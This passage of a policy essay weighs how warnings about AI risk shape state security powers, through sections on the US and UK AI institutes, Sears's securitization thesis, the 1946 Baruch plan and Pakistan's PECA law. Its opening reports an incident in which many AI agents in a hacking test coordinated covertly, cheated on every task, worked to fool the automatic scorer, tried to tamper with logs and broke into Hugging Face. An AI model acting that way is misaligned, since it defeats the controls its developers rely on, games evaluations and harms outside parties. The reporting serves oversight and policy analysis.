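All these proposals depend on the danger being real, and the best evidence so far is an accident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then invited in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control it. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

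Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly sealed in its own computing environment, had been communicating through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days working together on tricks to make the automatic scorer accept the cheating, and some tried to tamper with the logs. A summary by Argentina's defence university (UNDEF), *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

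The agents were trying to get a good score, and nothing suggests that they sought power for its own sake. The test may have encouraged them, because it instructed them to hack, and the investigators estimated that 30–40% of its targets were impossible to break in the intended way. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. The incident is therefore strong evidence that large numbers of agents can together defeat their developer's controls while pursuing an ordinary goal, though it is only weak evidence that AI will try to kill anyone. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

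The investigation had serious limits, which readers on the forum LessWrong listed when discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It covered mainly one week. The investigators could not question the model chiefly responsible because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They relied on another OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and it sometimes produced excuses for the agents. A version of that model had played a minor part in the attack. OpenAI could also redact the report, though the investigators state in the copy published by beSpacific that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in cases they noted.

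Hugging Face, not OpenAI, detected and contained the intrusion. Ahmed recounts that someone had already reported it to the FBI by the time OpenAI realised what had happened. This is good evidence that a company cannot be left to supervise and investigate itself, but it does little to show that an intelligence agency should do the job. One LessWrong reader suggested giving outsiders the kind of access that American air-accident investigators have, and a law could grant that access to a civilian body.

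### Two institutes change their names

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025, which helps show what happens to safety work when ministers redefine it as security.

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He took bias and freedom of speech out of its remit. He added a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study how criminals use AI to commit fraud and make child abuse images. He also promised closer work with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre.

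In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from the American institute's name, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but most of the jobs he gave the centre concerned national security. It would test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and look for back doors and covert influence in foreign AI. It would also resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

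The British institute has continued to study catastrophic risk. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers biology, chemistry, hacking, and whether models can copy themselves or hide their abilities. It also covers political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots, neither of which is obviously a security agency's concern. The originator of ControlAI's method complains that the report does not mention extinction, but the researchers have kept working on loss of control, the danger that worries him.

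The British change was therefore a small loss for people concerned only with catastrophe and a larger one for people worried about discrimination. Police forces and welfare offices are among the most likely users of biased AI, so removing bias from the remit also removed one reason for a state institute to examine the state's own conduct.

The American centre's best-known publication since the change is its September 2025 evaluation, which compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with American ones. The centre found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions, which is a useful warning to anyone choosing a model. But the centre, which was founded to test safety, also assessed political content by measuring how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's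 narratives. It continued to test American models too, and helped OpenAI find security flaws in one of its agents.

Neither case shows that safety researchers caused this by working with the security establishment. Kyle served a government that wanted faster growth from AI, and Lutnick served an administration that disliked regulation. Both might have cut the institutes further if the work had not also sounded like national defence. But neither institute's remit was set by statute, so a minister could change it without a vote in the legislature.

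## The view that the danger should be framed as humanity's, or as an ordinary risk

Some people accept the warnings about catastrophic AI risk but think it is a mistake to present AI as a threat to the nation. Some of them would present it as a threat to the survival of all humanity, hoping that rival governments will then restrain themselves together. Others would treat it as an ordinary risk and leave it to ordinary regulators and courts.

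### Ten threats to humanity

The historical argument for framing the danger as humanity's comes mainly from Nathan Sears, who was a political scientist at the University of Toronto. Sears asked why the great powers had taken extraordinary action against some dangers to humanity but not others. He compared ten attempts to persuade them to act, and studied three in detail.

In his scheme, an attempt failed if someone with a fair claim to be heard warned of a threat to humanity and proposed a way to survive it, but states did too little. Efforts against biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons, nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause) and the hole in the ozone layer succeeded at least in part. The failed efforts were those on international control of atomic energy, the abolition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency (a later campaign),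 biodiversity loss and AI.

Sears concluded that joint action had failed mainly because competing great powers preferred to treat the danger as a threat to the nation. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) follow Buzan and Wæver in suggesting that this is because humanity, unlike a nation, has no clear rival against which its people can define themselves.

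Other scholars dispute how Sears sorted his cases. Belfield (2023), a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, questions in the tribute *Nathan Sears* whether the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, since the Soviet Union broke it and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield also thinks limits on missile defences should have counted as a success. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) argues that no attempt at macrosecuritization has succeeded for nuclear weapons or climate change. With only ten cases, reclassifying two or three could change the pattern.

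A deeper problem is that rivalry could explain both the framing and the outcome. Governments that fear each other will talk about national survival, and they will also refuse to disarm, even if others frame the danger as humanity's. The successful agreements also required less of the great powers. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons let the five states that already had them keep them for the time being, whereas international control would have taken them away.

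### The atomic plan of 1946

The failure to control atomic energy is the closest of Sears's cases to the present argument about AI. In March 1946, seven months after the United States bombed Hiroshima, a group that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote a plan for the US State Department. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the group thought inspecting each country's work would not be enough. The group proposed a new United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and carry out all work that could lead to a bomb. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

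President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to lead the negotiations, largely because Congress found him acceptable. The original plan had left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International control*, a US government history. Baruch added them and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto a punishment. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave anything up. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

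Baruch presented his plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Only the United States had such weapons at the time. Gromyko's proposal also kept the veto. At the end of December the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and it never took effect.

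Both sides publicly spoke for the whole world, and Gromyko's draft called any violation a "crime against humanity". American officials had privately lost hope by the middle of the year and continued the talks for propaganda, while many of them expected to keep their monopoly for years. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, shows that he approved a proposal for permanent international control in November 1946, more than a year after he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

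This fits Sears's account, since both governments put their own security first. But Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes, and one of the most important had little to do with language. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed secrets that Moscow thought it needed to survive, even if both governments had sincerely wanted to save humanity.

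The case better supports acting early. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a 2026 journal article that builds on Sears, argues that leaders disagreed about the danger when the bomb was new. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered giving it up. By the time most people saw the danger, states had organised their defences around the bomb and could not easily abandon it. Nobody yet has a superintelligence to surrender, which should make an agreement easier than it was in 1946. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies lead the development of AI, that its supply chain is harder to monitor than a bomb's, and that there may be no equivalent of Hiroshima to frighten governments first.

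### Sears's thesis turned against Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner's case for a national project closely follows the pattern that worried Sears. In *Situational Awareness*, he mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. Of his seven uses of "existential", three concern a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to everyone. Critics who draw on Sears accuse Aschenbrenner of encouraging the race he claims to predict.

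The critics also cite history to argue that a government with a lead would not slow down for safety. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed, and in the late 1950s Americans feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. The critics add that a nuclear power might attack first if it believed a rival's superintelligence was about to make its deterrent useless.

Talk of national survival can also weaken ordinary regulation. When the US government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in 2025, the major AI companies filled their replies with appeals to national security, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Amazon wrote that open markets and technological dynamism were best for the country's security. The paper argues that once officials equate security with leadership in AI, it becomes almost impossible to argue for meaningful rules. The companies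 used a national threat to ask for less interference, which is the opposite of what Patel fears.

Aschenbrenner's defenders have good answers to some of this criticism. Word counts measure what he emphasised, but they are not evidence that he was wrong about China. His argument is weaker for dismissing a pause in a few words, but his critics have not shown that Washington and Beijing would agree to one. Some critics also argue in a circle. They say that national framing is dangerous because it leads to "macrosecuritization failure", but Sears's definition of that failure already includes an inadequate response to the danger.

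The two sides also disagree about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. Aschenbrenner thinks an extra six months could be enough. If he is right, a lead of a year or two would help a great deal, but it would help very little if the work takes decades.

Protecting the nation and protecting humanity may conflict less than either side assumes. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe a government that fears terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon, so it requires developers to limit what their models can do in biology. It acts for its own citizens but makes other countries safer too. The same is true if it makes companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, because the weights are then also harder for terrorists to steal. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, likewise argues that a state which ignores threats to civilisation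 undermines its own survival. On this view, the specific measure matters more than whom the government says it is protecting, and self-interest could lead states to negotiate. Self-interest would not help, however, if each state thought the AI race was worth winning.

### Who would act for humanity

A threat to the whole human race could justify harsher measures than a threat to one country, because almost any loss of freedom looks small beside extinction. Hobson and Corry (2023) make this objection to Sears in *Existential security*. They point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019), which holds that some future invention might let a few people destroy civilisation. In their reading, the hypothesis leads to global surveillance and police who intervene before anyone has done harm.

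Hobson and Corry also ask who would decide what humanity needs. No world government exists, so powerful states and their security services would do most of the enforcing and might present their own interests as everyone's. Sears acknowledged this problem in a message that Belfield quotes, asking who defines humanity "and for what ends" and admitting that his own work had glossed over differences.

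The successes on Sears's list did not lead to anything like Bostrom's world. The ozone treaty restricts the manufacture of certain chemicals, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. But the lack of inspectors made the convention easier for the Soviet Union to break, while the 1946 plan, which might have caught violations, was too intrusive for Stalin to accept. An agreement on AI would need enough inspection to catch violations, but not so much that governments refused to sign. Hobson and Corry's objection would be weaker if inspectors had fewer places to visit.

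### AI as an ordinary risk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, of the research group Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, favour moving AI into ordinary politics over time, though they do not dismiss the danger. They studied 25 texts from US government bodies, technical organisations and news outlets, labelling passages by subject. Some writers treated AI as a threat, naming an enemy and calling for urgent and exceptional action, while others treated it as a risk, describing conditions that might lead to harm and proposing precautions.

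President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly treated the danger as an ordinary risk. About 20% of the labels researchers attached to it concerned regulation, and fewer than 2% concerned militarisation. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, about 3% concerned regulation and 11% militarisation, and the researchers counted 696 references to China. They infer that an institution's structure and duties influence how it describes AI. That is plausible but unsurprising, since a national security commission has to write about national security. The figures also don't show whether the choice of words changed any policy.

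The practical part of their argument is stronger. They note that governments could adopt many proposals for AI without claiming an emergency. Biden's order required the developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and drug companies and aircraft makers have long had similar duties. Officials would probably need to present AI as a security threat first only for a much more ambitious scheme, in which a government registered, monitored and controlled every model above a certain level of ability.

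The order is an awkward example, however, because Congress had passed no law creating such a duty. Biden relied instead on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that the Pentagon later threatened to use against Anthropic. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. For a rule to be ordinary in law as well as in tone, it needs its own statute, which a divided legislature may take years to pass.

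The main weakness of this proposal is that it may take too long. *When is securitization morally required* argues that a duty to take emergency measures arises only from what people have already done about a threat by ordinary political means. That rule is sensible for a danger that grows slowly, but a fast one may leave no time to try ordinary politics first. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash in March 2019, which shows that an ordinary agency can act quickly if it already has the power. But they did so only after the two crashes had killed 346 people. An agency responsible for catastrophic AI risk would have to act before the first disaster, on evidence that the developer would probably dispute.

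Lawmakers could prepare for this by letting a regulator halt a model immediately on specified evidence, with a court hearing soon afterwards. This power would be ordinary under Floyd's test, because existing law would permit it. But the much vaguer shutdown power in Alex Sobel's amendment would also be ordinary if Parliament passed it, so calling a power ordinary gives little protection by itself.

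Managing a risk can also expand the state less visibly than declaring an emergency. An emergency is supposed to end, while a risk can justify precautions for as long as harm remains possible. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that this could make insecurity feel permanent and encourage people to monitor themselves. Hobson and Corry warn that it can spread security measures further than anyone originally wanted. People who want a ban object instead that a regulator who manages a technology has usually accepted that it will exist. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of how people talk about military AI and nuclear weapons, finds that governance increasingly favours risk management over disarmament or preventive bans. That would be a defeat for a group such as ControlAI, which wants nobody to build superintelligence.

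### Where the views part

Evidence could help settle four disagreements among people who fear that warnings will help governments expand their security powers, people who want security agencies to help, and people who would rather frame the danger as humanity's or as an ordinary risk.

They disagree about whether warnings lead governments to take new powers or merely give them an excuse to do so. Patel expects officials to exploit laws that the warnings inspire. Aschenbrenner thinks governments will take charge of AI anyway once they see what it can do, which would make the warnings much less important. Sears's followers believe experts can still influence how governments respond.

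Writers also disagree about the value of courts and a free press. Aschenbrenner relies on constitutional checks to restrain a secret national project, while Amodei wants new legal limits because he fears that AI will weaken the old ones. Supporters of ordinary regulation depend on courts even more, since they expect judges to stop a regulator that goes too far. The best test is to compare countries with similar laws but courts of different strength.

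They also disagree on whether governments have used talk of catastrophic AI risk in the same way as talk of disinformation. Patel's examples of abuse are mostly predictions about laws that do not yet exist, while many states already enforce laws against false news. Those laws apply directly to what people say, so they are easy to use against critics. A safety rule for AI models applies to a handful of companies, so it would be harder to use against critics unless officials could also use it to control the models' answers.

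The last disagreement is about wording. Sears thought that leaders who saw a danger as humanity's were more likely to act together, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that the language of risk makes cooperation easier than the language of threat. Patel doubts that careful terms will restrain an official who wants to stretch them. Both views could be right, because the wording of a warning may influence whether rivals negotiate, but a judge can enforce only the text of a law.

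## Pakistan: false news, AI and the power of the army

Pakistan is a good place to test whether warnings lead to new security powers or merely serve as an excuse for them. In December 2024 its army asked for stricter laws on speech, and the president signed one within two months. The army has ruled the country for much of its history and remains powerful under elected governments. It also faces armed insurgents at home and a hostile neighbour, India, whose supporters spread false stories about it.

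### From terrorism to reputation

In December 2014 the Pakistani Taliban attacked the Army Public School in Peshawar and killed 144 students and staff. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif's government responded with a 20-point plan against terrorism that extended to online speech. Global Voices' *Criminalized and silenced* recounts that the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA) followed in 2016. Much of the act deals with cybercrime such as hacking, identity theft and child pornography. But Section 20 also made it a crime to damage someone's reputation online with false information, and Section 37 let the telecommunications regulator block material it considered unlawful.

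Civilian politicians have wanted these powers as much as generals have, at least while in office, and later governments tried to extend them. Imran Khan's government issued stricter rules on removing online content in 2020. In early 2022 it bypassed parliament with an ordinance raising the maximum sentence for defaming a person or institution from three years to five, but the Islamabad High Court struck it down as unconstitutional. Khan lost power that April. His party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), now opposes PECA, which investigators have used against its members.

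### "Digital terrorism"

The army's commanders complained of a propaganda campaign within days of Khan's fall, according to Journalism Pakistan's *Conference takes notice of propaganda against the military* (2022). Khan's supporters were posting on social media in large numbers, and many blamed the army for interfering in politics.

Two years later, at a conference on 30 May 2024 chaired by the army chief, General Asim Munir, the commanders repeated the complaint but used a new term, condemning "politically motivated and vested digital terrorism". Business Recorder's *Formation commanders say politically motivated 'digital terrorism' meant to sow discord* reported that they accused conspirators with foreign help of using lies and fake news to divide the armed forces from the people. The commanders named no party, but Arab News' *Pakistan army top commanders decry cross-border attacks from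 Afghanistan, ‘digital terrorism’* (2024) described the phrase as a veiled reference to Khan and the PTI.

In July, the army's spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, openly called the PTI's online criticism of the army digital terrorism, according to The Diplomat's *‘Digital Terrorism’* (2024). ARY News reported that he defined it as spreading lies, propaganda and fake news by phone or computer. He added that digital and physical terrorists both target the army and its bond with the public. Munir repeated the warning in an Independence Day speech in August. Hussain and Ahmed (2024) point out in *'Digital terrorism' spurs debate on social media use in Pakistan* that he did not distinguish between people who want the army out of politics and separatists who shoot at soldiers.

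This is a near-textbook case of securitization, in which the army declared the threat and sought to protect its own public standing. Pakistani law had no offence called "digital terrorism", so the phrase had no legal effect by itself, but it made insulting a general online sound like an attack on the country. Meanwhile, militant violence was getting worse. On 26 August militants attacked police stations, railways and highways in two provinces, killing more than 70 people. A journalist in Peshawar told Hussain and Ahmed that the attention to online critics could distract troops from fighting militant groups.

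On 26 November 2024 security forces broke up a march by Khan's supporters in Islamabad. Authorities issued PECA arrest warrants for 150 journalists that month over their coverage of the crackdown, according to Global Voices. Authorities could therefore already use the existing act against many reporters. On 5 December army commanders nonetheless called for "stringent laws and regulations" against the unethical use of free expression and complained of "malicious propaganda" about the army's deployment in the capital, according to The News' *Military asks govt for law to check ‘unethical’ use of freedom*. A day later the information technology minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, told a Senate committee that the government would amend PECA to deal with fake news. She said the aim was not to restrict the internet or free expression, according to *Pakistan Army Chief calls for action against fake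 news* (2024), a note by the Pakistani campaign group Digital Rights Foundation.

The timing suggests that the army got what it asked for, but doesn't prove that its request led to the law. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had approved a draft amendment in May 2024 that included a new authority under the technology ministry. The generals probably added pressure for a bill that civilian ministers already wanted.

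### What the 2025 amendment changed

The Senate passed the amendment on 28 January 2025 and the president signed it the next day, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. A journalist immediately challenged it in the Lahore High Court, arguing that the government had rushed it through without consulting the press.

Section 26A is the best-known provision of the *Prevention of Electronic Crimes (Amendment) Act, 2025* (The Gazette of Pakistan, 2025). It makes it an offence to intentionally spread information that a person "knows or has reason to believe to be false or fake" and that is likely to create "a sense of fear, panic or disorder or unrest" among the public. The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a fine of two million rupees (about $7,100), or both.

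The act doesn't define "fake", and it doesn't require that anyone panic. The phrase "reason to believe" is more dangerous, because it allows a court to convict someone who sincerely thought a story was true. It could cover a reporter who publishes an allegation of corruption after an official has denied it.

The amendment also provided for four new bodies, and the federal government has a strong hold on all of them.

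| Body | What it does | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Social Media Protection and Regulatory Authority | Orders platforms to remove material, and can block a whole platform | The government appoints the chair and five members; three more are officials, including the top civil servant at the interior ministry |
| Social Media Complaint Council | Receives complaints from the public | The government appoints the chair and members; one is a technology ministry official |
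| Social Media Protection Tribunals | Hear appeals against the Authority and enforce its orders | The government appoints all three members of each tribunal for three years and can remove them for "inefficiency" |
| National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA) | Investigates and prosecutes offences under PECA | The government appoints its head for three years |

The Authority must act on a complaint about false information within 24 hours. It may order the removal of anything that is against "the ideology of Pakistan" or contains "aspersions" against a person, expressly including members of the armed forces, judges and legislators. The act defines an aspersion as false and harmful information that damages a reputation. A government-appointed panel with a day to decide will often have to guess whether an allegation against a general is false.

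The NCCIA replaced the cybercrime wing of the Federal Investigation Agency (FIA), a national police body. When NCCIA officers form a joint team with another police force, the team may ask any intelligence agency for help. This gives the army's intelligence service a lawful way to become involved in cases about criticism of the army.

### Who has been charged

At least nine journalists faced prosecution under PECA between January and the autumn of 2025, according to *Pakistan* (2025), a statement by the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) that draws on figures from two ministries. The interior minister, Mohsin Naqvi, told parliament that there were 187 cases under Section 26A alone, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *187 Cases Registered Under Amended PECA to Curb Digital Misinformation*. An FIA official told Global Voices that there had been 670 cases under all of PECA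 by June 2025, and that 83 members of Khan's party faced charges. The total of 670 is a poor measure of censorship because it includes ordinary cybercrime. The charges against Khan's party are better evidence, since a neutral law against panic would be unlikely to catch so many members of one opposition party.

Digital Rights Foundation's *Probing Attacks on Journalists* lists seven journalists and what officials accused them of. Farhan Mallick, founder of an online media channel, allegedly ran "anti-state" videos. Waheed Murad, a reporter, allegedly posted misleading material that stirred hatred of officials. According to *Is Pakistan's cybercrime law silencing dissent?* (Janjua, 2025), both had reported on the army's alleged role in politics. One accusation against Murad was that he had shared an investigation into a general. Police accused a third man, Khalid Jamil, of "mocking, ridiculing,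 and maligning state institutions".

A fourth journalist, Muneeb Indhar, allegedly used derogatory language about President Asif Ali Zardari on Facebook. The other three cases concern local and provincial government. Iftikhar Ul Hassan posted about officials' action against a housing scheme in Punjab. Muhammad Aslam Chaudhry posted a video claiming that a town in Punjab had used poor materials on a World Bank-funded road. According to the police complaint, he lacked the technical expertise to make such a claim. RSF says he took the report down as part of a settlement. Irfan Khan wrote that senior civil service posts were being sold for up to 25 million rupees. None of the seven cases involves a deepfake, a militant group or an Indian account.

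Only three of the seven cases, those against Mallick, Murad and Jamil, include a charge under Section 26A. The others rely mainly on Section 20, which parliament passed in 2016. The new offence therefore made it easier to prosecute reporters, but the government already had ample legal means to do so. Campaigners who look for attacks on the press chose the cases on the list, and some of the minister's 187 cases may concern people who caused real panic.

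The state has continued to bring cases. In June 2026 the reporter Razi Tahir got bail in a case over an allegedly false post on X (Journalism Pakistan, *Journalist Razi Tahir gets bail in PECA case*). In November a Karachi court indicted a well-known television anchor (Pakistan Press Foundation, *Iqrarul Hassan indicted in cybercrime case over alleged anti-state posts*, 2026).

### What the courts have done

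Pakistani judges have sometimes ruled against the authorities. In July 2025 a magistrate ordered the blocking of 27 YouTube channels at the NCCIA's request, without notice to their owners. Journalists in exile ran several of the channels. In September a higher judge ruled that the magistrate had no jurisdiction, and RSF counts 11 channels that were restored. But according to the Digital Rights Foundation, the judge added that the telecommunications regulator could still act against the channels itself.

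Challenges to the amendment as a whole moved slowly. The Islamabad High Court postponed a hearing scheduled for 18 September 2025 without setting a new date, and RSF reported petitions pending in three other courts, including the Supreme Court. In 2022, the Islamabad High Court had taken only weeks to strike down Khan's ordinance.

Two lawyers, Imaan Mazari and her husband, Hadi Ali Chattha, received the harshest sentences. Mazari had defended journalists and activists charged under PECA. Police arrested the couple on 23 January 2026 over a protest. The next day a court sentenced each of them to 17 years on several PECA charges over social media posts, according to Dunya News' *SC disposes of Imaan Mazari, Hadi Ali Chattha's appeals* (2026). Pakistan Today's *Imaan, Hadi seek early SC hearing in Peca case* (2026) reports that in June they were still asking the Supreme Court for an early hearing.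 The Supreme Court suspended the sentences and granted them bail on 17 September.

Within hours police arrested them again in a different case, over allegations that they had blocked roads and created a security risk during a foreign cricket team's visit in October 2024. On 29 October an anti-terrorism court sentenced each of them to ten years. They appealed to the Islamabad High Court on 6 November, arguing that the trial had been unfair, according to The Express Tribune's *Imaan, Hadi challenge 10-year sentence in IHC* (2026). Five days later the Supreme Court closed a related set of appeals and left the matter to the High Court.

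The second case suggests that redrafting PECA would not be enough to fix the problem. A better definition of false news would not have kept Mazari and Chattha out of prison, because prosecutors could also use a 1997 anti-terrorism law.

### The interception system and the firewall

The state also uses methods other than charging people for posts. In September 2025 Amnesty International published *Shadows of Control*, based on a year's investigation into two systems that Pakistan bought abroad. Amnesty's summary of the findings, *Pakistan*, describes a phone interception system and a national firewall for internet traffic.

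The regulator requires telephone companies to pay for the interception system's equipment and install it where "designated agencies" can use it. These agencies include the armed forces and Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), the main spy agency. An officer who enters a phone number can get the phone's location, calls and text messages. A linked program shows whom the person called and when, which websites they visited, and whether they seem to have used WhatsApp or a virtual private network (VPN), which hides what a user is doing online. If a website is encrypted, the officer can see that the person opened it but not what they read there.

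Dawn's *Pakistani authorities allegedly spying on millions through mass surveillance systems* (2025) reports that the companies must make it possible to monitor up to 2% of their customers at once. Pakistan has roughly 200 million mobile subscriptions, so the 4 million figure that made headlines is the system's capacity. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many phones they are monitoring on a given day. Amnesty's technologist told Reuters, in a report carried by RNZ (2025), that the number under surveillance could be higher than 4 million because all four major mobile operators have been ordered to connect to the system.

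The firewall inspects data passing through the network, identifies the site or service it belongs to, and can slow or block it. It can also block VPNs. Amnesty says it can handle two million active sessions at a time. A session is a single connection between a device and an online service, and one phone may have several open, so this is not a count of people. The first version dates from 2018 and used equipment from the Canadian company Sandvine. In 2023 the authorities replaced it with technology from the Chinese company Geedge Networks. Amnesty believes this technology is a commercial version of China's national firewall. Just before the February 2024 election, network measurements showed that users in Pakistan could not reach the websites of the PTI or Fact Focus, an investigative news outlet.

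The evidence for the interception system is unusually good because much of it came out in court. Bushra Bibi, Khan's wife, sued after someone leaked recordings of private calls between public figures, and the case exposed the regulator's orders to the companies. Amnesty's account of the firewall relies on leaked Geedge documents and trade records. The government denied in August 2024 that a firewall was slowing the internet, and it later did not answer Amnesty's letters. Pakistani law requires a warrant for some surveillance, but Amnesty found that the authorities often ignore this requirement.

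Neither system arose from fear of AI. The interception technology has been in use since 2007, nine years before PECA and long before people in Pakistan spoke of digital terrorism.

### Where AI comes in

The clearest official use of AI to justify a new agency came in December 2024, when the Senate unanimously passed a bill for a National Forensic Agency to examine electronic devices, deepfakes and other digital evidence. This power is fairly modest, and a competent laboratory could even help a defendant by showing that a recording is fake. The far more intrusive PECA amendment, which parliament passed the following month, doesn't mention AI or deepfakes.

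AI became a bigger theme after India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. During the fighting, a deepfake circulated of Chaudhry, the army's spokesman, in which he seemed to admit that Pakistan had lost fighter jets. In June a former consultant to the Prime Minister's Office wrote in Dawn that AI had become "a national security issue". The writer described fake combat footage and doctored satellite images spreading within minutes of an Indian strike on an airbase, and proposed a response unit that would put civilian and military intelligence officers under one command with AI experts and media analysts. The unit would coordinate with telephone companies and the army's media wing. The writer also called for labels showing where content came from and lessons in spotting fakes, neither of which requires intelligence officers.

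Fakhar (2025) goes further in *AI and PSYWAR*, published the same month, arguing that hostile states and militants are using AI for psychological warfare against Pakistan. The publisher is the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies, an Islamabad think tank whose president is a retired air marshal. The paper's introduction warns of propaganda that divides the state from its citizens and leads to "internal turmoil", and cites an article on AI's "perilous role" in mass protests.

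That citation is the only support offered for a link between AI and protest. It is a footnote to a sentence about bots spreading manipulated content on social media, and the sentence doesn't mention protests. The cited article appeared on the website Modern Diplomacy on 7 December 2024, eleven days after the crackdown in Islamabad and two days after the commanders asked for new laws. Fakhar gives no example of AI leading people to protest. Pakistanis had obvious reasons to march that November, including the imprisonment of a former prime minister.

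Some of the paper's other evidence is thin too. In April 2025 a forged letter claimed that about 250 officers and 1,250 soldiers had resigned from the army. Fakhar concludes from its careful design, its language and its glowing colours that AI wrote it, but anyone with a word processor could have made it. Fakhar also claims that a Taliban deepfake of a religious leader set off sectarian clashes in 2023. If true, this would be the paper's best argument for urgent action, but Fakhar's only source is an article on a news website.

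Fakhar does, however, criticise PECA for its vague terms and for treating the promotion of sectarian hatred as cyberterrorism, and describes this as an attempt to restrict speech "under the pretext of combating fake news", so the paper does not simply argue the army's case. One sentence in the literature review comes close to a warning of catastrophe, citing two Serbian scholars who think AI might start wars on its own through unpredictable propaganda. But Pakistani security writers are mostly concerned with AI as a tool of India and the insurgents. People who warn about losing control of AI have had little discernible influence on them.

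### The government's case

Ministers can point to a real problem. In 2022 researchers at Stanford University described a covert Twitter campaign in support of the Indian army, which Fakhar traces to the official account of an army corps based in Srinagar. In 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found about 1,400 accounts on X and Facebook that had used AI since 2021 to promote India and attack its rivals. Fakhar concedes that nobody has independently verified the Indian government's direct involvement in that network. Within Pakistan, *Digital Warfare* (Aziz, 2024) describes how the separatist Baloch Liberation Army used Telegram and the video site Rumble to publicise its attacks of August 2024.

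The law minister, Azam Nazir Tarar, told Janjua that every country has laws against sensationalism and that Pakistan's constitution allows limits on speech. The constitution does permit reasonable restrictions for national security and public order, among other purposes. Tarar also said that parliament's job is to legislate and that preventing misuse is up to the executive, but the executive is the party accused of misuse. The interior ministry has said that Section 26A does not apply to good-faith journalism. The section contains no such exception, however, so a later minister could abandon that position.

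A larger weakness is that the law doesn't fit the threat. The people who run Indian networks are mostly out of reach of Pakistani police, and a three-year sentence will not deter an insurgent who is willing to die. Section 26A works best against people who live in Pakistan, post under their own names and have something to lose, such as reporters. Police can use PECA against deepfakes, and officers in Punjab opened three such cases in February 2025, according to a news report that Fakhar cites, but a much narrower law would have covered those cases.

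### How much the warning mattered

Of the five questions for recognising capture, the one about earlier demand has the clearest answer here. The state could intercept calls by 2007, block websites by 2016 and filter the national network by 2018. Khan's government wanted longer sentences for online defamation in 2022, and by April that year the army was complaining about propaganda. The 2025 amendment doesn't mention AI, so its text would probably be the same if deepfakes didn't exist. Fear of false news mattered more than fear of AI, because it gave ministers a respectable reason for a bill that also protects generals from insult.

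The definitions cover much more than the actual harm, and the known cases involve critics of the army, opposition members and reporters on local corruption. Courts have given some of these people relief, often on narrow grounds, and the amendment has no sunset clause. The threat was real, but the powers were excessive, and they gave the army and the government protection from criticism that had nothing to do with India or terrorism. This is a case of capture, and the evidence is stronger than for the American telephone programme, because investigators found no sign that the NSA had used its records against political opponents.

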